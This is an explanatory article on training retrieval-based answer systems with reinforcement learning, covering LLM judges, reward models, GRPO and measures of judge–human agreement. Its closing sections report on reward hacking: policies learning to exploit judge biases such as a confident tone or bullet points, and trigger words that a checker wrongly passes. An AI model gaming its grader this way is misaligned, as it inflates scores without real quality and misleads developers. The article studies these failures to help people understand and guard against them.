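# LLM judges and human raters as training rewards for retrieval-based answer systems

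## How an answer system is trained on ratings of its answers

An answer system is a program that retrieves documents for a question and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Researchers also call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they use "deep research" for more elaborate forms that run many searches and write long reports. A large language model writes the answers and often runs the searches too. Developers can improve that model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a rater grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number assigned to each answer is called the reward.

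The grade can come from a person, a reward model (a model fitted to stored preferences that scores new answers) or an LLM judge (a language model prompted or trained to grade answers). A rater that agrees with people on existing answers can still be a bad target once training pushes the answer system towards high grades.

### From a question to a cited answer

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, give a typical question of the kind people post on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five": how do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems? (They do have a net of nerve cells, so a good answer has to correct the question.)

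*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to answer questions in a loop. The policy writes its reasoning, then a search query between two markers. Software detects the markers, sends the query to a search engine and adds the returned passages to the policy's context. The policy then reasons again, perhaps searches again, and stops when it writes a final answer or reaches its action limit. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop for long reports and adds a citation action that links a claim to a retrieved snippet. For the jellyfish question, the result might be three paragraphs on the nerve net, with a source for each claim. A rater grades that text, say 0.6 out of 1, and the grade goes to the training algorithm.

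In this kind of training, called "end-to-end", one policy does the whole job and receives a single reward after the final answer. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with training one module, such as the query planner, while everything else stays frozen. If the jellyfish answer scores badly because a careless second query brought back pages about stings, the reward doesn't identify that query as the cause, so the good first query, the bad second one and the writing are all penalized equally. *MEMENTO* (2026) trains an agent that reads long material in successive windows and keeps notes, and even notes from the earliest windows are rewarded or penalized according to the final outcome.

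This can still work, because over thousands of questions careful queries appear more often with good answers than with bad ones. But the method is noisy, and Shi and colleagues list sparse rewards, overlong responses and unstable training among its problems. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved passages out of the update because the policy did not write them.

Training described as rewarding only the final answer often scores other things too. Shao and colleagues add auxiliary rewards for correct format, searching and citation quality. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on questions that mix text and images, subtracts penalties for behaviour such as repeating a search.

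### Why matching a reference answer is not enough

The reward that takes the fewest resources is exact match, which needs no rater. Jin and colleagues extract the policy's final answer and compare it with a reference string. On seven question-answering datasets, their larger model improved by 41% over RAG baselines and their smaller one by 20%. They avoided a learned reward model partly because it would take more resources and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the particular form of a reward. The choice makes sense for a name or a date because correct answers look nearly alike, so a mismatch usually means an error.

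Two good answers to the same question may share few phrases. The older remedy was to score partial overlap, for instance with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference have in common. Krishna and colleagues built a system that topped a public leaderboard and scored higher on ROUGE-L than answers written by people, yet human judges preferred the human answers in 68% of comparisons under one setting of the system and 72% under another. When they replaced the retrieved documents with random Wikipedia passages, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Training a policy on ROUGE-L would therefore do almost nothing to make it retrieve relevant documents.

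Overlap scores match human ratings less well on open-ended questions than on closed factual ones. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of 2,079 answers from seven language models. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the human ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.29, depending on which model had written the answers, while a GPT-4 judge with a fine-grained prompt reached 0.55 to 0.84. On closed factual questions built from Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L did better than the judge, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.75 compared with 0.34 to 0.60.

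Word overlap can be a usable reward for long text when good references exist. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts matching short word sequences. When chatbot answers were compared with five references written by language models, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one human users preferred in 74.2% of pairs. A large reward model matched users' preferences in 77.6% of pairs, and always choosing the longer answer did so in 65.1%. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with BLEU as the reward averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks, against 45.9 for the same model trained with a reward model. But most of the training prompts were writing tasks, not questions with sources to cite, and overlap with a reference cannot show whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

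Some developers keep the reference answer but replace the string comparison with a judge. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trains with a language model that scores the final answer 1 if it matches the reference in meaning and 0 if it doesn't. *Long-MDR* allows any score between 0 and 1, so a mostly correct list earns partial credit. Both still need a reference answer for every training question. When no single reference can represent a good answer, the reward has to come from a rating of the answer itself.

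### Three routes from a rating to a reward

The classic route starts with people comparing answers. A rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Raters may see the sources too: in WebGPT, an early answer system from OpenAI, they could consult the evidence documents, according to *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). Developers then fit a reward model to the stored choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

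$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the reward model's score for answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by maximizing the average log probability it assigns to the raters' choices. In practice, the reward model is a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves the formula's predictions unchanged.

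The data behind these scores record which answer won each comparison, but not why. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked who the South African president was. The losing answer was "Jacob Zuma". The winning answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the reader should check the latest sources. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, so the reward model has to learn from many such pairs which qualities raters prefer. The basic formula also assumes that all raters share one underlying scale of quality, although they differ in expertise, attention and values.

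A second method is the same except that a language model replaces the human rater. The language model picks the better answer in each pair, developers store the picks, and the same formula turns them into a reward model. Liu and colleagues use the method's usual name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and treat it as an extension of the human method. The reward model's scores approximate the judging model's preferences, including its mistakes, and fitting the reward model can add further mistakes.

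Developers can also have an LLM judge grade every new answer during training, without first fitting a reward model. The judge can read the answer alongside its sources, and developers can change the grading criteria just by editing the prompt. Each answer requires at least one call to a language model, and often many. Shao and colleagues switched off their citation reward after 650 training steps because it no longer improved performance and its many calls slowed training dramatically. They switched it back on late in the run, when citation quality dropped.

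People could in principle grade answers during training too, but they almost never do because there are too many. Each training step of DR Tulu used 32 questions with eight answers each, or 256 answers, and the final run took 4,000 steps over 70 days. Each answer was a report with citations, and raters would have had to grade about 1.02 million of them, or 256 every 25 minutes, day and night. At five minutes a report, that would take about 85,000 hours.

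People rate answers before reinforcement learning begins. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, developers trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts using the reward model instead of human raters, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When a paper reports training on "human" reward, the reward usually comes from a model of human choices, and those choices were between answers written before the current policy existed. To keep the reward model from becoming outdated, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, proposes continually retraining it on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

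### Scoring, comparing and checking a rubric

Human and model raters can judge answers pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise judging, the rater gives a single answer a number, which can be used directly as the reward, but only if 0.7 means roughly the same thing from one answer to the next. In pairwise judging, the rater only picks the better of two answers, so they don't have to apply a scale consistently. These choices don't record how much better an answer is, and they have to be converted into scores, either with a Bradley–Terry model or by counting wins among several answers to the same question. Counting wins can take many comparisons, since eight answers make 28 pairs.

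A rubric splits the verdict up. It lists criteria for one particular question, a judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results. Shao and colleagues, who use rubrics to train a research agent, compute

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, j_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $j_k$ is the judge's verdict on it: 0, 0.5 or 1. Weights can be negative, for faults. A rubric for the jellyfish question might give weight 3 to correcting the premise about nervous systems, weight 2 to explaining how the nerve net coordinates swimming, and weight −1 to padding about stings. An answer that corrects the premise, half explains the swimming and pads scores (3 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Without the padding it scores 0.8.

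The rating criteria determine what training can improve. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for long answers and found that strict rewards for supported claims improved support but reduced coverage. Coverage improved when they used rubrics of key points alone, but the answers were less grounded in sources.

### From a reward to a change in the model

Many recent answer systems turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm grades them on a curve. Suppose it writes four answers about jellyfish and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. The deviations from it are 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3, their squares average 0.045, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.21. GRPO subtracts the mean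 from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.41 |

(Software that divides the sum of squares by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.245 and advantages of ±1.22.)

The model is trained on the values in the last column. Every token the policy wrote on the way to answer A, including its search queries, becomes somewhat more likely, and every token it wrote on the way to D becomes somewhat less likely. B and C have no effect. Because end-to-end training shares credit across all the tokens in an attempt, a sensible query that happened to precede answer D also becomes less likely. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the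 group's mean instead, which saves the compute needed to train that network.

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability a lot in one step. A penalty on the distance between the current policy and a reference version, usually the model before this stage of training, discourages large changes that build up over many steps. Without this penalty, the policy may learn to give answers that score well only because of the rater's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

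GRPO suits Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to all the scores. The subtraction also means that four answers with identical scores provide no training signal, however good or bad they are. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same advantages as the jellyfish example, ±1.41, although a gap of 0.01 may only reflect variation in the judge's scores between calls. *Long-MDR* omits the division for this reason, which makes the advantages in the narrow group one-thirtieth as large as those in the jellyfish example.

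Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses stored pairs of answers to raise the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. It needs no separate reward model or live grading. Liu and colleagues derive it from the Bradley–Terry formula and the same distance penalty, so it also assumes that a single score per answer explains people's choices.

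## Measuring how far judges and people agree

Before using a judge as a reward, developers usually run it on answers that people have already rated and report how well the two sets of ratings match. The same judge can look good or poor depending on which measure of agreement they choose.

### Matching labels

Percentage agreement is the share of items that the judge and a person label the same way. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs, each an answer sentence and a passage it cites. Both labelled the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none. The cells below are percentages of all pairs (four of the nine inner cells come from subtracting the others from the totals).

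| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

The diagonal adds up to 56% agreement. Some of that is luck, because two raters who never read the passages would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that luck:

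$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is $(p_o - p_e) / (1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The assessors chose "full" 2,752 times out of 6,742 and GPT-4o chose it 3,110 times, so both would choose it by chance in 0.408 × 0.461 = 18.8% of pairs. For "partial" (1,652 and 2,421 times) the figure is 8.8%, and for "none" (2,338 and 1,211 times) it is 6.2%, which brings the total to 33.9%. The observed agreement was 56%, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33, or a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

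GPT-4o chose "none" about half as often as the assessors did, so perfect agreement was impossible. Given how many times it used each label, its labels could have matched theirs on at most 5,615 pairs, or 83%, for a kappa of 0.75.

Kappa in this basic form counts every mismatch equally, although confusing "full" with "none" is a worse mistake than confusing "full" with "partial". Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a mismatch into account:

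$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. If full, partial and none count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and disagreement is the squared difference, then labels one step apart have a disagreement of 0.25, and full and none have a disagreement of 1. One-step differences make up 36.6% of the pairs and full-versus-none differences 7.4%, so $D_o$ = 0.166. With $D_e$ = 0.334, alpha is about 0.50. Treating all mismatches alike would give an alpha of 0.32, close to kappa. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each person has rated only some of the answers.

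Both coefficients can be low when nearly every item deserves the same label. Suppose two raters each check the same 100 citations and each flag five as unsupported, with only one citation on both lists. They agree on 92 of the 100, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal answer systems at Bloomberg, recommends Gwet's AC2 for such lopsided data because its estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each label is. But if the reward is meant to catch unsupported citations, the low kappa is the more useful figure, because the raters agreed on only one of the nine citations that either of them flagged.

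### Matching order

Often the order in which raters rank items matters more than the label they give each one. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two raters rank the same items. It is the share of item pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 submitted systems by average support, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a tau above 0.79. If there were no ties, the two rankings put about 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

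Pradhan and colleagues computed several of these measures for six judges against human ratings. Four of the judges show how much depends on the choice:

| Judge | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 42% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26% | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 matched the human label least often of the four but was second best at putting items in the right order. A judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh will produce this pattern.

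Many human ratings are choices between two answers. The obvious measure is how often the judge gives the preferred answer the higher score. The area under the curve (AUC) also uses the size of the judge's lead, meaning its score for the first answer minus its score for the second. The AUC is the probability that this lead is larger in a random pair where people preferred the first answer than in a random pair where they preferred the second. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The curve plots correct calls of "first" against false ones as the lead required for that call changes.)

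Suppose people preferred the first answer in two pairs, where the judge's leads were +0.3 and −0.1, and the second answer in two others, where its leads were −0.2 and +0.1. The judge picked the winner in two of the four pairs, a hit rate of 0.5. If we compare each lead in the first group with each lead in the second, the first group's lead is higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC is higher than the hit rate because the judge's two mistakes were narrow.

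### Ranking systems and ranking answers

A judge can rank systems well while misjudging many individual answers. In this invented example, three systems each answer four questions, and people and a judge mark each answer as good (1) or bad (0). Each cell gives the human mark first and the judge's second.

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Human total | Judge total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
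| A | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge and the people give each system the same total, so system-level agreement is perfect and tau is 1. But they agree on only six of the 12 answers, the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0. For each system, the judge wrongly passes one answer and wrongly fails another, and these errors cancel in the total. Averaging over many questions also removes such errors from the TREC rankings, so tau for systems can be 0.79 even though only 56% of labels agree. Averaging does not remove a preference that favours one system on every question.

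Training relies on comparisons between answers to the same question. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, for example, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train the AI search feature of the Chinese platform RedNote with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A judge whose scores reflected only how easy each query was would therefore be no help, because training depends on the order of the answers and the gaps between their scores. In the table, people rated one answer above another to the same question in six pairs. The judge agreed with people on the order of one pair, tied three and reversed two.

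The comparison is also harder during training because a single policy wrote all the answers, so they tend to be more alike than answers from different teams' systems.

Landesberg (2026) measured how much the two kinds of agreement differ in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores stored with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers and 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), because some prompts got weak answers from every system and others got strong ones.

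Landesberg then picked the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt. This captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, and it found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time. Ties were a large part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also reports bunched scores, with judges often giving preferred answers more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less. In GRPO, two answers with the same score get the same training signal, even if one is better.

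Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. But that test had only two answers per choice, and 500 of its 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer. When Landesberg tested four answers, comparing every pair and accounting for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

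GPT-5.2, a better judge, narrowed the gap on 500 of the prompts, with a correlation of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and captured 69% of the possible improvement. The test most like training was a pilot in which one model wrote all the answers. The overall correlation there was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. This is a very rough estimate because the pilot had 24 prompts. Landesberg did not train any model on these scores.

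The mix of answers in a test can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 had become no better at telling similar answers apart. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.63 for human-written responses and about 0 for model-written ones. Putting more examples in the prompt, and selecting them with some randomness, raised the second figure to 0.66. A training judge grades only model-written answers, so a test on human-written ones gives little evidence of how well it will do.

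### The ceiling set by human disagreement

People disagree with one another, so no judge can match all of them. If raters' errors are independent, averaging more raters gives a steadier target. Write $R_1$ for the correlation between two single raters. The reliability of an average of $k$ raters, and the highest correlation any judge can expect with that average, are then

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

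If a single rater's reliability $R_1$ is 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability $R_3$ of 0.75, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average is 0.87. Even a judge that scored quality perfectly would reach only 0.87, because the panel's average still contains some error. A correlation of 0.6 should therefore be compared with 0.87 rather than 1.

The ceiling applies to the panel's average, and a judge can match that average better than most panel members do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), people rated how well advertisements fitted into chatbot answers. A GPT-5 judge's ratings correlated more strongly with the average of the other raters than 29 of the 36 raters' did. The average of two randomly chosen raters matched the rest of the group about as well as the judge did. Adding more people to that average improved the match substantially, but averaging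 several runs of the judge helped only a little, because repeated runs of one model share most of their errors.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison with individual raters into a formal test of whether a judge can stand in for one member of a panel. It needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 items:

1. Remove one person from the panel.
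2. For each item, check whether the judge's rating or the removed person's is closer to the ratings of the people who remain. A tie counts for both.
3. Work out how often the judge was at least as close as the person, and how often the person was at least as close as the judge.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
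5. Test statistically whether the judge's figure is higher than what is left. If it is, the judge beats that person.
6. Repeat for everyone on the panel, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the removed person is closer 20 times, the judge is closer 15 times and they tie 65 times. Ties count for both, so the person scores 0.85 and the judge scores 0.80. If the person is an expert, the allowance lowers 0.85 to 0.65, and the judge wins clearly (the test statistic is −2.5). If the person is a crowdworker, the allowance lowers it only to 0.75, and the judge does not win (the test statistic is −0.8). A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough for the price, not that it is as accurate as the person it replaces.

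Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on eight of them. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where experts rate summaries of news articles. Both are closer to grading long answers than most of the other tasks, which include labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews and describing skin lesions. When the prompt included four rated examples, two of the models passed on SummEval. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people rated different items. It replaces one human rating per item with the judge's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. Language models passed in about half of the real-world set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

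In both tests, the panel is the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always returns the panel's majority label or average score. If the panel as a whole is wrong about something, a judge has to make the same mistake to get the best possible result.

### Answers with more than one defensible rating

Disagreement isn't always error. Suppose a cited passage states that jellyfish "respond to touch" and the answer states that they "feel" it. A rater who must say whether the passage supports the answer could reasonably choose yes or no, depending on what "feel" means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish forced choice, where raters must pick one option, from response sets, where they mark every option they consider reasonable.

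Forcing raters to pick one option loses information. An even split between yes and no may mean that raters hold firm, opposite views, or that every rater thinks both options are fine and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets, meaning the options each rater considers reasonable, only if the instructions specify what to do when several options seem right. Adding a "maybe" option would do this if raters were told to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable.

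Measuring agreement by forced choice, where raters must pick a single option, can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. A judge and a person may consider the same options reasonable but pick different ones, so they appear to disagree. Another judge may happen to pick the same options as people while differing from them about which options are reasonable. On a task of labelling comments as toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges by forced-choice agreement, and Mistral Small ranked second from last. Mistral Small ranked first when agreement was measured using response sets, which include every option a rater considers reasonable. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral's were.

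The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The datasets held only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying their assumption about how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other. The results therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead under plausible conditions, but not how often it does. The method covers only scales with separate options, not continuous scores.

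For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their experiments, using 100 paired ratings worked almost as well for selecting judges as using full response sets.

### One judge and two panels

Every measure so far compares ratings with other ratings, which tests reliability, or how consistent ratings are with each other. Validity is whether ratings measure what they are supposed to measure, and a rater's scores can be reliable without being valid.

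*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports on two small judges that scored consistently but agreed poorly with people. Llama 3 8B scored 300 short answers three times each and gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of them. However, its scores had a correlation of just 0.28 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same score all three times for 92.3% of the answers, and its correlation with the human average was 0.34. The average correlation between any two human raters was 0.97, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judges' low correlations.

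A human panel can be consistent in the same unhelpful way. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the fact that SummEval has two separate panels. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written of 100 news articles. Both panels scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, score every summary and compared its scores with each panel's average:

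| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge's scores would look fairly good to a developer who had only the expert ratings, but almost random to one who had only the crowd ratings.

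Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not guessing. For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, so both panels would have passed the usual check. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's poor predictions were not due to its being too weak. Narayanan also tried six versions of the judge, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

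Narayanan then looked at what each panel's ratings depended on. The system that wrote the summary explained 18 to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The crowd ratings therefore could not be used to separate good systems from bad ones, which is the benchmark's purpose. The source article explained 11 to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Most of the agreement among crowdworkers remains unexplained. The article accounts for only a small part of it, and neither summary length nor a tendency to give one overall impression on all four scales explains the rest.

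The study doesn't establish that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which probably made them agree more. The crowdworkers rated once and alone, so Narayanan cannot separate the effect of who the raters were from the effect of how they worked. The LLM judges all came from one model family and used one prompt template, and the material was news summaries, not answers with citations.

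Narayanan checked 13 collections of human ratings that researchers use to test judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison on individual items. Most of the others don't have two identifiable groups of people rating the same items, so a developer who uses them to choose a training judge can't find out whether a different panel would have preferred a different judge.

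## Why some rating errors damage training and others do not

Two raters can agree with people equally often and still have opposite effects on training. Rating errors damage training when the policy can change its answers so that the rater makes more mistakes in the policy's favour.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

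$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Rating errors can be noise, which varies by chance from one rating to the next, or bias, which depends on features of the answer, such as its length or tone, and recurs in answers that share those features.

Suppose two answers have a true quality of 0.60 and 0.55, and the worse one uses bullet points. A judge adds 0.20 to every answer out of leniency and another 0.10 for bullet points, so the scores are 0.80 and 0.85. The 0.20 cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The 0.10 puts the worse answer ahead, so training makes bullet points more likely. Leniency does matter at the top of the scale, where two unequal answers may both get full marks.

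Noise can also reverse the order of two answers, but it isn't tied to any particular feature of the answers, so the mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of them. Noise does make training slower, because doubling it quadruples the number of gradings needed to detect the same difference in quality.

More training doesn't cancel a bias, because the policy can produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias in the policy's scores while average true quality stays flat or falls.

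### A judge that passes wrong answers

Some judges only pass or fail an answer. Suppose a judge passes right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$0.9p + 0.2(1 - p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

The 0.2 is leniency that applies equally to every answer, so it cancels within a group. The 0.7 is the extra reward for being right, which would be 1 with a perfect judge. It equals the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, a difference statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$.

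*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO in which the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. In this model, accuracy rises towards 100% when $J$ is positive, stays the same when $J$ is zero and falls towards zero when $J$ is negative. When half the policy's answers are right, the judge above pushes the policy towards right answers about 70% as strongly as a perfect judge would. The slowdown from judge errors grows near the end of training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, but with a judge that marks some right answers wrong, it falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Halving the share of wrong answers then takes 2 times as many total steps, compared with 1.4 times as many under a perfect judge.

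Some models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Now suppose a confident tone raises the pass rate of wrong answers to 50% and leaves right answers at 90%. A plain answer earns less than 0.5 whenever $0.2 + 0.7p < 0.5$, so a confident wrong answer beats any plain answer that is right less than about 43% of the time. More generally, a confident answer earns $0.5 + 0.4p$:

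| Answer | Chance of being right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.55 |
| Confident | 50% | 0.70 |
| Confident | 30% | 0.62 |
| Confident | 0% | 0.50 |

The confident tone adds $0.3(1 - p)$ to the reward, so the increase is largest on questions the policy usually gets wrong. A policy that switched from plain answers to confident ones would get more reward even if its accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. Its accuracy would have to fall to 12.5% before the switch stopped increasing its reward.

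A test before training might not reveal the problem. If only 2% of wrong answers have the confident tone, the judge passes 20.6% of wrong answers overall. Once training has spread the tone to all wrong answers, the judge passes 50% of them, and $J$ falls from about 0.7 to 0.4.

### Which errors the policy exploits

Training can reinforce a rating error only if the error occurs on answers the policy produces. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker whose errors they controlled. In some runs, the checker passed any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", according to Gupta and Joshi's survey.

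Models that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to reason correctly, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number as its output. Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-token phrases and found that the result depended largely on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in bad answers caused collapse. Phrases that appeared in good answers spread even if they were rare at first, until nearly every answer passed and the model had little to learn from the equal scores. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers faded away and did no damage.

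The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses both above and below the correct number made more errors at first than one that accepted them on only one side. But the one-sided checker led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. Rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

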